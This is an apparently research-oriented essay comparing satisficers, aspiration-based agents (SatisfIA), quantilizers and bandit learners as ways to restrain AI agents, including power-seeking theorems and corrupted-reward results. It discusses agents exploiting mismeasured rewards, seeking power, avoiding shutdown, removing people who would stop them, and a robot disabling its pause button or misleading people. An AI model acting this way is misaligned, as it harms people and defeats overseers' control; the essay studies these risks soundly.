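A gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips yields 10 paperclips on average, so an agent of the first kind finds it satisfactory, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. An agent of the second kind places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth, so it values the gamble at only $9 \times 10^{-100}$ and would rather make nine paperclips. It would not want to become an ordinary paperclip maximizer, because that maximizer would take the gamble.

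An agent of the second kind therefore escapes Armstrong's argument, but only because it already maximizes a quantity that has an upper limit. It can always increase its expected utility a little by making more certain that it has nine paperclips, so it again recounts them endlessly. Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that satisficers of the first kind tend to become maximizers, that those of the second kind already are, and that the rest of their dispute was about words.

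Both versions have counterparts in the bandit literature. Armstrong's version corresponds to satisficing regret, which compares the target with an arm's average reward. An arm that gives a reward of 100 in one round out of a hundred and nothing otherwise averages 1, so it meets a target of 0.75. The second version corresponds to a variant by Reverdy and colleagues that applies the target to each round's reward. It would rate this arm very poorly, because the arm falls short in 99% of rounds. The second version therefore protects against long shots, but not against an exploit whose measured reward is high in every round.

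### Undefined behaviour and the upper bound

By 2015, Armstrong had come to think that the real problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined. Nobody has specified what counts as the "minimum" that people imagine a satisficer will do to reach its target. Armstrong described an agent that can reach its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, but it could also turn itself into a maximizer of almost anything, or send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, as long as the button gets pressed. All of these are compatible with its goal, so designers who want a modest choice have to build in a rule that produces one. Sat-UCB's guarantee also leaves the choice open, since it holds whichever seemingly satisfactory arm the algorithm uses.

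Armstrong's next idea was to add an upper bound. *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which has to keep its expected utility between a lower bound $q$ and an upper bound $r$. It will not generally turn itself into a maximizer, since a maximizer's expected utility might exceed $r$. A companion post, *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), explains that an ordinary satisficer is always allowed to maximize, because any plan with higher expected utility than an acceptable plan is also acceptable. This no longer holds with an upper bound, since a plan's expected utility can then be too high.

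How much the upper bound restrains the agent depends on where it is set. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and pick one, which becomes its utility. Picking at random gives an expected utility of 1/2, and always picking the larger number gives 2/3. If the bounds are just above and below 1/2, the agent can pick at random but cannot always pick the larger number. If they are just above and below 2/3, it has to pick the larger number nearly every time, so it behaves almost exactly like a maximizer.

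Even well-placed bounds leave a loophole, as Armstrong himself pointed out. The agent can stay within them by mixing an extreme plan with a deliberately inefficient one. At the support desk, a program that must keep its average between 0.74 and 0.76 could send reply D to three customers in eight and reply A to the other five, for an average of 0.75. If D is an exploit, three-eighths of the customers still get it, because the upper bound limits only the average, not the individual choices.

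It can also give an agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose an agent needs to keep its probability estimate for some event between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video would show whether the event happened. Armstrong noted in the discussion under the post that not watching the video is then a good move. A good-enough learner has no such motive, since evidence about an arm can only help it find one that meets the target.

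### Counting utility functions

Armstrong's arguments concern what a satisficer might do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, considered what various kinds of agents would do under most utility functions. An agent seeks power, in their sense, when it moves to situations from which it can reach many outcomes. Avoiding shutdown is a simple example, because an agent that has been shut down can't bring about anything further.

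Their introductory example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in some order. There are six possible orders. A maximizer picks the outcome with a utility of 10, and a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes with utilities of 10 and 5:

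| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer's chance of dying | Satisficer's chance of dying |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The maximizer chooses to survive in four of the six cases. The satisficer favours survival in two cases and is evenly split in the other four, so it never favours death. On average, both survive two-thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes require survival. Each outcome has each utility equally often across the six cases, so any rule that depends only on the utilities and always picks an outcome will pick each one a third of the time.

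Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind this result retargetability. Let $A$ be a small set of outcomes (here, death) and $B$ a larger one (the two fruits). Let $p(A \mid u)$ be the probability that the agent picks something in $A$ when its utility function is $u$. The decision procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some swap of utilities between outcomes turns every utility function for which the agent favours $A$ into one for which it favours $B$. If there are $n$ such swaps, and they never produce the same utility function twice, the procedure is $n$-retargetable. In Pac-Man, one swap exchanges the utilities of death and the cherry, and another exchanges those of death and the apple, so $n = 2$.

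The theorem then follows by counting. Each utility function that favours $A$ has $n$ partners that favour $B$, and no two functions share a partner. So among all the rearrangements $u'$ of any given utility function,

$$\#\{u' : p(B \mid u') > p(A \mid u')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{u' : p(B \mid u') < p(A \mid u')\}.$$

The theorem does not require the agent to be good at getting what it values. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it covers satisficers that pick uniformly among the options above a threshold, as well as agents that minimize their utility. It also covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided that $B$ contains $n$ relabelled copies of $A$ and the relabelling leaves the agent's set of options unchanged. The theorem does not apply to an agent that always goes left whatever its utility function, because that agent is not retargetable.

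The theorem is general enough to cover agents whose targets are meant to restrain them, such as the agent that picks reply C because C has the lowest average at or above the target. That agent's choice depends only on expected rewards. In the Pac-Man example with a threshold of 3, it would pick the outcome with a utility of 5, which is death in two of the six cases, the same one-in-three average as for the maximizer. But the theorem depends on how many outcomes an agent can reach, not on how far its choice exceeds the target. If the danger is that very high measured rewards tend to be exploits, the theorem does not show that a modest agent is as likely as a maximizer to pick an exploit.

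The maximizer and the satisficer also behave differently under individual utility functions, but the averages in the table are equal because these differences cancel out over the six orders. If death has a utility of 10, the maximizer always dies and the satisficer dies half the time. If death has a utility of 5, only the satisficer ever dies, and if it has a utility of 0, neither does.

### The bandit case

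One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a bandit problem from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player's first action can be to go up, down, left or right, or to jump. They treat these actions as five arms with fixed, noiseless rewards, and separate "down" from the other four. The learner is $\varepsilon$-greedy, so it usually picks the arm that looks best so far but explores with probability $\varepsilon$. After $T$ trials it settles on the arm with the highest estimated reward.

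The rewards have no noise, so the learner settles on the best arm once it has tried it. The probability that it never tries that arm is at most $(1-\varepsilon/4)^T$, which is about 0.6% for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 100 trials. The learner therefore behaves almost exactly like a maximizer, and swapping the reward of "down" with that of any other arm redirects it to that arm. There are four such swaps, which makes the learner 4-retargetable. For any set of rewards, the rearrangements that lead it to favour the group of four outnumber those that lead it to favour "down" by at least four to one.

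This learner has no target and looks for the best arm, so it is not a good-enough learner. But good-enough learners that treat their arms alike are retargetable too, by the same reasoning. If two arms' rewards are swapped, Simple-Sat's chances of settling on each arm are swapped too, and the theorem requires only this symmetry.

This is less alarming than it sounds. With five arms, it means a learner is more likely to end up on one of a given four than on the fifth, if all assignments of rewards to arms count equally. This would matter for safety only if the larger group were the dangerous one. Turner and Tadepalli write that retargetability over actions seems less concerning than retargetability over final outcomes, though also less useful in practice.

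Their discussion of the same game shows why this distinction matters. Suppose the player dies unless the first action is "down". A procedure that is retargetable over actions will tend to choose one of the other four, and die. But most reward functions over outcomes favour staying alive, because a living player can reach many more outcomes, so an agent that maximizes such a reward will tend to choose "down". The same kind of counting therefore gives opposite predictions, depending on whether one rearranges the rewards of actions or of outcomes. Only the second prediction concerns power-seeking, and an ordinary bandit problem has no later outcomes whose rewards could be rearranged.

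An agent must also be able to find outcomes to be retargetable over them. Turner and Tadepalli contrast two learning algorithms, DQN and Go-Explore, in Montezuma's Revenge. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing its rewards for collecting items cannot redirect it to other rooms. Go-Explore explores much better and probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable. If so, the theorem applies to a satisficer that has learned to reach many outcomes, however lenient its target is.

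### The assumption of random choice

Jobst Heitzig, who works on SatisfIA, accepts that the argument applies to maximizers, to satisficers that pick at random among acceptable plans, and to quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a list of candidate plans. SatisfIA does not propose any of these agents. Heitzig wants an agent to use explicit safety criteria to choose among the plans that would meet its target, such as how much power each plan would give the agent. He suspected that the broader claim, that every scheme based on expected utility has the same tendency, also tacitly assumed a random choice.

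Heitzig overstated the mathematical case for his side, because Turner and Tadepalli's proof covers any rule that depends only on expected utilities, whether or not it picks at random. But he was right that the proof does not cover his designs. A rule that also considers how much power a plan gives the agent can treat two plans with the same expected utility differently, and rearranging the utilities will not remove its bias against power. The theorem does not address whether designers can measure power well enough for this to work.

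Heitzig agrees with the critics about plain satisficers. He points out that unsafe ways of reaching a target may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. He also agrees that a limited goal can bring an agent into serious conflict with people. One commenter described an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips. If people would shut it down on learning of this goal, getting rid of them might be the surest way to achieve it. Heitzig answers that a well-designed system should refuse such a task, so the protection again comes from something other than the target.

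### Do the theorems predict anything?

A more basic objection is that counting utility functions is a poor guide to what real agents will do. Thorstad (2026) makes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He directs it at an earlier theorem that covered only optimal agents, which Turner and Tadepalli later generalized, but he expects many of his criticisms to apply to the later theorems too.

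Thorstad begins by distinguishing three claims that writers on the subject often conflate: that power is useful for many goals, that agents with those goals will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. The first does not imply the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The theorem for optimal agents concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad argues that it would take a further argument to show that such behavior leads to the disempowerment of humanity, and that the theorem's proponents have not supplied one.

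He then argues that the same counting can also favour harmless behaviour. Suppose designers replace an agent's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is true, and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a capable agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and would not care how many there are. But then the number of states is also a bad guide to whether it would avoid an ordinary shutdown. A defender could answer that only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about should count. That seems reasonable, but it requires knowing something about the agent's goals, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed not to require this.

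Thorstad's last objection is the most relevant to satisficers. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and a crime comes out best in 18 of them. It would be absurd to conclude that he was lucky not to be a criminal, because he did not get his values by a random draw from these arrangements. Similarly, training does not draw an AI agent's utility function at random from all its rearrangements. A satisficer with Thorstad's values and a threshold of 0 would help the lady every time, because no other option meets the threshold.

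This objection seems right about predictions for a particular agent. The theorem describes a tendency across rearranged utility functions, and turning it into a probability requires an assumption about which of them designers are likely to end up with. Still, designers do make mistakes that rearrange rewards, such as the one that puts reply D first at the support desk. But that mistake has a specific cause, and how often such mistakes favour dangerous options depends on software and training, so it can't be determined by counting rearrangements.

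The criticism may also be weaker for very powerful agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals, such as power, are useful for almost any final goal. It concludes that this idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A program that chooses among four replies to a complaint has no such chance, whether it satisfices or maximizes.

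## The view that a reward target can restrain an agent

Armstrong's satisficer can meet its target in any way, including by becoming a maximizer. Heitzig sees this freedom as an opportunity, because an agent that does not need the best plan can pick, from the many that are good enough, one that looks safe. The SatisfIA project, which he leads, has built planning algorithms on this idea and proved that they meet their targets. The proofs do not cover safety, which depends on which of the good-enough plans the agent picks.

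### Why no objective may be safe to maximize

Heitzig set out his reasoning in *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, last updated in 2024. A powerful agent that optimizes an objective can make the world much worse unless the objective matches human welfare almost perfectly. Welfare theorists have disagreed for centuries about what welfare is, so nobody can write down an objective that matches it. It is also unclear whether anyone can keep AI systems from becoming powerful. Heitzig concluded that we must prevent any powerful AI agent from optimizing for anything. This is an argument from caution, because it rules out optimizing any objective only on the grounds that imperfect ones can lead to disaster.

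The SatisfIA project instead proposes giving the agent constraints on results, which it calls aspirations. On its website, the project suggests that a climate-managing system should keep global warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP, rather than maximize some complicated function of temperature and GDP.

The project also adopts several hypotheses for the sake of argument. The first is that programmers should write the agent's decision procedure by hand, because a procedure that emerges from training might turn out to be a maximizer. The second is that research should begin with agents that already have a good model of the world, and deal with learning later. The third is that some safety criteria, such as how much an action changes the world, apply to almost any task and do not require the agent to understand human values.

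### Hitting a target instead of clearing it

*Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of a household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to have about five to spare. Each week it sends a robot to buy 21 apples, plus enough to bring the spare stock back up to five. If three apples are left, the target is 23, and buying 30 would miss it by as much as buying 16.

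An aspiration-based agent aims for the expected total of some quantity to equal a target or fall within an interval. More of the quantity need not be better, and the post's examples include global mean temperature and the position of the agent's right thumb. A satisficer's goal, by contrast, has no upper limit. At the support desk, sending reply D to everyone satisfies the goal "at least 0.75" but not the goal "exactly 0.75".

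SatisfIA's website describes satisficing as a way to stop searching early, much as bandit researchers do. SatisfIA rejects this approach because it does not protect against Goodhart's law.

The project's researchers count dimensions to describe how much freedom an aspiration leaves. At the support desk, a policy consists of four probabilities, one for each reply, that add up to 1, so three can vary freely. Only one policy maximizes the average reward. If the average must be exactly 0.75, two probabilities can still vary freely, and if it may lie anywhere between 0.74 and 0.76, all three can vary within limits. A satisficer that accepts any average from 0.75 upwards has even more freedom, so freedom alone does not restrain an agent. The upper limit has to exclude policies such as sending D to everyone, and some criterion other than reward has to guide the choice among the rest.

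### How the agent plans

The project turned to planning after the learning experiments in *Aspiration-based Q-learning* ran into trouble. Its basic algorithm assumes that the agent has a model with the probabilities of each action's results. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. For each available action, work out the highest and lowest expected totals that it could still reach after taking that action.
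2. Give each action its own target. This is the current target if it lies in the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. Pick two candidate actions, one with a target at or below the current target and one with a target at or above it. Safety criteria can guide this choice.
4. Choose between the candidates at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out at the current target.
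5. Take the chosen action and see what happens. Then set a new target at the same relative position in the new range of feasible totals as the action's target had in the old one.

Suppose that one action is worth 2 and another is worth 10, that the task then ends, and that the target is 5. The probability of the second action is

$$p = \frac{5-2}{10-2} = \frac38,$$

so the agent takes the first action with probability 5/8, and the expected total is 5/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 10 = 5.

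When a task has several steps, the target changes along the way. Suppose the robot can walk to the market, which always gets it there in time, or take the bus, which does so with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Walking lets it reach any expected number of apples from 3 to 6, and taking the bus any from 2 to 4, so it can meet a target of 3.5 either way.

If the robot takes the bus, its target of 3.5 apples is three-quarters of the way from 2 to 4. When it reaches the market, it aims three-quarters of the way from 3 to 6, at 5.25 apples, so it buys six with probability 3/4 and three with probability 1/4. The target rises because successful trips have to make up for those on which the robot comes home with nothing. Two-thirds of trips succeed, so the overall average is still two-thirds of 5.25, or 3.5 apples.

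*Aspiration-based designs 2* proves that the expected total equals the original target if that target was initially feasible and the agent's model is correct. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. Step 4 keeps the average over actions on target, and step 5 does the same for the average over an action's possible results. The proof holds for any pair of candidates that satisfies step 3.

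The algorithm still involves some maximization. To find the highest feasible total in step 1, the agent has to work out what a maximizer would do, and sometimes it has to maximize too. If neither candidate's range includes the target, the agent either takes the lower candidate and maximizes from then on, or takes the higher one and minimizes from then on. It can avoid this by picking a candidate whose range includes the target, if there is one.

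### Several targets at once

Most real tasks involve more than one quantity. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024, with minor corrections in 2025), Dima, Fischer and colleagues give the example of buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. The aspiration is now a region in a space with one axis for each quantity. The region must be convex, meaning any mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable.

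The feasible totals also form a region, which can have a complicated shape. Dima and colleagues replace it with a simpler shape inside it, such as a triangle for two quantities or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner is the expected result of following one fixed policy. At every step, the agent picks one candidate action freely and one for each corner as a counterweight. It then chooses randomly among them, giving the free candidate the highest probability that keeps the expected totals within the aspiration.

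Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall in the required region, again assuming a correct model and a feasible aspiration. The proof also requires a finite environment in which the agent can never return to an earlier state. The computing time for preparing a task grows linearly with the number of possible transitions. How it grows with the number of quantities, $d$, is partly a conjecture. In simulations with up to eight quantities, the search for suitable corners needed fewer than $2d+1$ attempts on average.

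The quantities can also be probabilities of events, so a designer could require a success probability of at least 90% and a probability of some accident of at most 1%. Unlike a reward target, this limits a harm directly, but only if the designer has listed the harm and the agent's model can predict it. *Aspiration-based designs 2* describes a hypothetical later version in which the apple-buying task also requires the 5% quantile of the number of surviving humans to be at least 8 billion.

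In one respect the algorithm does the reverse of what Armstrong predicted, because it can turn a satisficer into an agent that has to avoid maximizing. Dima and colleagues note that if an agent starts with the goal "at least this much", its range of acceptable totals may shrink as it acts, until the upper end is below the maximum. Its programmers wrote this shrinking into a procedure that the agent cannot change, but that does not stop it from building a maximizer. The project's researchers recognize that preventing this would take another rule, and they have set the problem aside.

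### Choosing the safer of two plans

Walking and taking the bus are equally acceptable plans for the robot, since both have an expected total of 3.5 apples. The project has proposed several criteria for choosing between plans like these.

One is the variance of the total. Another, which Dima and colleagues call disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or wanted to cause disorder. It is the largest Shannon entropy, or unpredictability, that the agent could give to the course of events. An agent with a low disordering potential cannot do much damage of this kind even if it tries, so the criterion is loosely related to power-seeking. A third criterion compares the agent's behaviour with a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do the same job. In an earlier post, the project also suggested the expected distance between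 the state of the world at the start and at the end. Applying these four criteria to the robot's two plans gives:

| Criterion (lower is safer) | Walk | Bus | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the total | 1.25 | 7.25 | Walk |
| Disordering potential | 1 bit | 1.6 bits | Walk |
| Deviation from default, if people nearly always take the bus | Large | Small | Bus |
| Expected change in the number of apples at home | 3.5 | 3.5 | Neither |

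The criteria conflict even for a shopping trip, so a designer must decide how to weight them. Dima and colleagues do not specify the weights, and they advise against strictly minimizing any of the criteria, because optimizing a safety measure can also have unintended consequences. They suggest that the agent choose at random, giving safer-scoring actions a higher probability. They also regard randomness itself as a safeguard, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Heitzig's doubt about plain satisficers applies here too, because unsafe actions may not be rare.

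Simple criteria meant to prevent extreme actions can fail badly. The project's researchers considered an agent that must collect 14 apples in a week and can pick at most six a day. When they had it avoid targets near the edge of what was feasible, it picked six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and none after that. When they had it avoid large daily harvests instead, it picked none for four days and then two, six and six. Neither criterion took into account anything beyond the next step, but disordering potential does.

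None of these criteria was designed to detect exploits, and the support desk example shows how they can miss one. A program can average 0.75 by sending B and C equally often, or by sending D to three-eighths of the customers and A to the rest. For any one customer, the chance of a click on "solved" is 75% either way, so the variance is the same. D always gets a click, so its result is predictable. If clicks are the only uncertainty, minimising disordering potential therefore means choosing the mixture with D, which has about 0.6 bits against 0.8 for the other. A penalty for deviating from a default policy would count against D if the support staff seldom used it. The example is a harsh test of disordering potential, which is meant for agents that could disorder much larger systems, but the exploit is an ordinary one.

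### Ice ages and heat waves

The mixture of A and D is a mild case of a more general problem. Suppose someone asks an agent to restore the climate to its pre-industrial state and specifies only the expected global mean temperature. *Aspiration-based designs 2* points out that the agent could hit this target by causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect at random, with suitable probabilities.

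The project's answer is that its algorithm can choose moderate actions. If an action's range includes the target, the agent can take that action without mixing it with others. An agent that also takes variance into account will prefer plans whose results stay close to the target. But the proof that the agent meets its target would hold equally for an agent that tosses a weighted coin at the start and then either maximizes or minimizes until the end. The choice of candidates rules out the ice age, and the theorem does not cover that choice.

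The project's researchers are also reluctant to have the agent always choose the least variable option, because near the end of a task only one action may hit the target exactly, and safety criteria could then not affect the choice. Several of them believe that randomness tends to make an agent safer. That is plausible when the agent picks among moderate actions, but the climate example shows what can go wrong when it picks between extremes.

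A target can also bring maximization back in another form, as with Armstrong's agent that endlessly recounts its paperclips. In the discussion of *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig says his agents aim for a probability of success well below 100% to avoid this. This works, but an agent that must succeed with a probability of exactly 95% has to fail on purpose one time in twenty if it has a method that never fails. An interval that extends up to 100% would remove the need to fail, but it would also allow endless recounting.

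Another commenter in that discussion thought the real problem was any highly competent agent whose goals differ from ours, whether or not it optimizes. To this commenter, a world that is 10% paperclips and 90% other things we don't care about is no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig replied that people might survive in the first world but not the second. He agreed, however, that giving up optimization is not sufficient for safety, though he describes it as necessary. The project presents aspirations as a potentially necessary part of safety and does not claim to have a complete plan.

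Reward targets may not even be necessary, because designers can apply the same safety criteria to a maximizer by subtracting a penalty for unsafe behaviour from its reward. The best argument for a target is probably that a maximizer will accept any finite penalty if the extra reward is large enough. An agent that only has to hit a target gains nothing from extra reward, so it has no reason to accept more danger for it. But if every plan that hits the target is dangerous, the agent will choose a dangerous plan.

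### Saving trials and keeping options

A good-enough learner such as SELECT can settle on D without penalty, but an aspiration-based agent with a target of 0.75 fails if it makes the same choice, because D overshoots the target.

Good-enough learners and aspiration-based agents also choose differently among acceptable options. Good-enough learners tend to favour the arm that is easiest to confirm as acceptable, while an aspiration-based agent uses its safety criteria. If those criteria are poor or wrongly weighted, the agent's choice may be poor too.

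The biggest difference between a good-enough learner and an aspiration-based agent is that only the learner saves effort. It needs fewer trials, and uses the extra rounds to collect reward from an arm it already judges good enough. The aspiration-based agent needs about twice as much planning as a maximizer, because it has to work out both the highest and the lowest feasible totals. But it gains a wider choice of plans, which it can use for safety.

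The two aims can even conflict. An agent needs good estimates of both arms to average exactly 0.75 by mixing D with A, but SELECT avoids the trials that would provide them.

### From reward targets to human power

Since the correction to the paper by Dima and colleagues in 2025, Heitzig has published work on a different kind of objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Heitzig and Potham, describes a robot that has no reward target and does not try to find out what people want. Its objective is to increase people's power, which depends on how many different goals they could reach. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. With the parameter that Heitzig and Potham use, a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, has none. The objective gives more weight to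 people with little power. Under this objective, no gain for someone who already has a choice between two options can make up for taking away another person's last such choice.

The robot maximizes this objective "softly", by choosing actions at random but giving better ones a higher probability. Heitzig and Potham do this partly because their measure may miss some important aspect of power, which full maximization could then drive to a very undesirable state. With the setting in their experiment, an action with half the expected loss of another is 32 times as likely to be chosen. The robot therefore still pushes quite hard towards high values of its objective, and its safety depends heavily on that objective being good. This departs considerably from the project's earlier hypothesis that an agent should not maximize any function of the state of the world.

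In the experiment, a person in a small grid world was stuck behind a locked door, and the robot was not told where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but the test was very small, and Heitzig and Potham expect less welcome behaviour in other settings. A robot that considers itself very useful to people might disable its own pause button, or mislead people about one another if that helped them reach their goals.

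In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive much of the measure's form from axioms, which gives it a stronger theoretical basis. They leave tests of the approach to a companion paper. The robot again softly maximizes human power and has no target at which to stop.

Heitzig has also tried to restrain a language model through instructions. In an online comment, he describes a bot that runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and is told to increase human power but "not to maximize" it. The bot frequently leaves out the second part and tells people that it is trying to maximize human empowerment. He remains sceptical that anyone can verify the safety of a system whose decision-making comes from training, though he concedes that systems with hand-written decision procedures are not yet as useful.

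The design he favours in the same comment again uses a threshold. The system would first discard every action that has more than a small probability of reducing people's overall power. It would then score the remaining actions for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and choose among them at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. The threshold limits the risk to people but does not cap an action's score.

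## Whether a target helps when the measured reward is wrong

If reply D is an exploit, a maximizer at the support desk settles on it, and SELECT usually does too. But reply C also meets a target of 0.75, so an agent that picked one of the two at random would avoid the exploit half the time. If many honest replies met the target, it would nearly always avoid the exploit. Such random choice is the main way a target can help when the measured reward is wrong. Some good-enough learners get this protection too, although nobody designed them to be safe.

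### Choosing at random among high rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that move between a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward and a measured reward between 0 and 1, and in a corrupt state the two differ. In one example, a robot that does housework finds that water from the shower shorts out the sensor measuring its reward, which then gives the maximum reading.

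If anything at all can be corrupt, no agent can do well. The robot might decide to ignore the shower and bake cakes, but perhaps the cake readings are the false ones. Everitt and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, even the best agent's worst-case loss of true reward is at least half that of the worst agent. They therefore assume the following:

- At most $k$ of the $m$ states are corrupt.
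- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in a state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For any level $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least a tenth of them have a true reward of 0.9 or more.

A maximizer can still lose nearly everything under these assumptions, because the state with the highest measured reward may be corrupt. An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximize expected true reward can do just as badly. The agent that Everitt and colleagues propose instead wanders around until it has visited every state. It then picks at random among the states with a measured reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, its average loss per step is in the long run at most

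$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{k}{(1-\delta)\,m}\right).$$

The bound is lowest when $\delta = 1-\sqrt{k/m}$, where it equals $1-(1-\sqrt{k/m})^2$.

With 100 states and one corrupt state, the best $\delta$ is 0.9. At least ten states then qualify, and in the worst case the corrupt state is among them and has a true reward of 0. The agent has at least a 90% chance of picking an uncorrupted state, which has a true reward of at least 0.9, so its expected true reward is at least 0.81. No state has a true reward above 1, so the expected loss is at most 0.19.

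Here $\delta$ corresponds to the target $S$, and setting it too high is as bad as setting it too low. With $\delta = 0.5$, the exploit is one of at least 50 qualifying states, but the agent may receive a reward of only 0.5, and the bound rises to 0.51. With $\delta = 0.98$, there may be only two qualifying states, and the bound is again 0.51. With $\delta = 0.99$, the exploit may be the only qualifying state, so there is no guarantee.

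Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had a measured reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four good tiles with a reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles had a reward of 0.1. Q-learning, a standard learning method that maximizes measured reward, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of at most 0.03. With four good tiles, the agent with a target averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, close to the 0.72 that an even choice among the five tiles with high measured reward should give. With two good tiles, it averaged 0.50 to 0.62. With one, it averaged 0.05 to 0.38, below the 0.45 that an even choice between the good tile and the corrupt one should give. These are averages over 100 runs, and in any single run the agent may settle permanently on the corrupt tile.

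This agent visits every state, including the exploit, before it chooses, rather than stopping once it finds a good-enough one, so the target saves no trials. The protection comes from picking at random among the states that meet the target, and another method has the same effect and takes fewer resources.

### When a good-enough learner is a quantilizer

Everitt and colleagues took the idea of choosing randomly among good options from quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, motivates it with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

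A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of options that are usually fairly safe, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by measured reward and draws at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping the options' relative probabilities. It therefore picks any given option at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. If harm is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{quantilizer}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{base distribution}].$$

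The designers need to know only that the base distribution rarely produces harmful options, not which options are harmful. Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected measured reward of all rules with this guarantee for every possible kind of harm.

Now take a bandit learner with a very large number of arms. It draws arms one at a time from a base distribution, finds out each arm's average measured reward, and keeps the first arm that meets the target $S$. Let $b(a)$ be the probability of drawing arm $a$, and let $q$ be the total probability of the arms that meet the target. The learner ends up with an acceptable arm $a$ if it rejects some number $j$ of arms and then draws $a$, so the probability of this is

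$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(1-q)^j\, b(a) = \frac{b(a)}{q}.$$

A quantilizer would pick $a$ with exactly this probability. The learner is therefore a quantilizer simply because it stops at the first acceptable arm, without ranking the arms, and Taylor's bound applies to its final choice. The expected number of draws is also $1/q$, so a target that shortens the search also lowers the bound on harm.

The two uses of satisficing are most closely connected because shortening a search can also make its result safer. In Russo and Van Roy's simplest example, a learner that accepts the first arm within 0.05 of the maximum needs about 20 tries. They valued the short search for its own sake, but it also means that the learner settles on any given arm at most about 20 times as often as a random draw would. That limit is a safety guarantee if random draws are safe.

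Suppose that one arm in ten meets the target, and that an exploit with a base probability of 0.001 has the highest measured reward of all. Different rules settle on the exploit with the following probabilities:

| Rule | Chance of settling on the exploit |
|---|---|
| Take one arm at random | 0.1% |
| Take the first acceptable arm (10 draws on average) | 1% |
| Take the best of 10 arms | 1% |
| Take the best of 100 arms | 10% |
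| Take the best of 1,000 arms | 63% |
| Draw 1,000 arms and pick an acceptable one at random | 1% |

With ten draws, a maximizer is no more likely to pick the exploit than a satisficer. So the protection comes from drawing few arms, or from ignoring how far each arm exceeds the target. A target gives the learner a reason to do one or the other, while a maximizer allowed 1,000 draws will use them all. The satisficer's choice also ranks slightly higher by measured reward, at the 95th percentile on average against the 91st for the best of ten, because about a third of the time none of the maximizer's ten arms meets the target.

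Noisy rewards weaken the result somewhat. Suppose the learner tests each arm so strictly that it rejects half of the honest arms that meet the target, but never rejects the exploit, which exceeds the target by a wide margin. The chance of settling on the exploit rises from 1% to 2%, and the expected number of draws rises from 10 to 20. The relationship between search and harm still holds, but $q$ must now mean the share of arms that pass the test.

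### How learners lose this protection

Most algorithms in the bandit literature do not stop at the first acceptable arm. With a thousand arms, one exploit and no noise, Simple-Sat would try each arm once and then choose the exploit. SELECT's maximizing subroutine usually leads it there too. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm tests all the arms in parallel, so the arm with the widest margin usually passes first. To behave like a quantilizer, it would have to finish testing one arm before starting the next.

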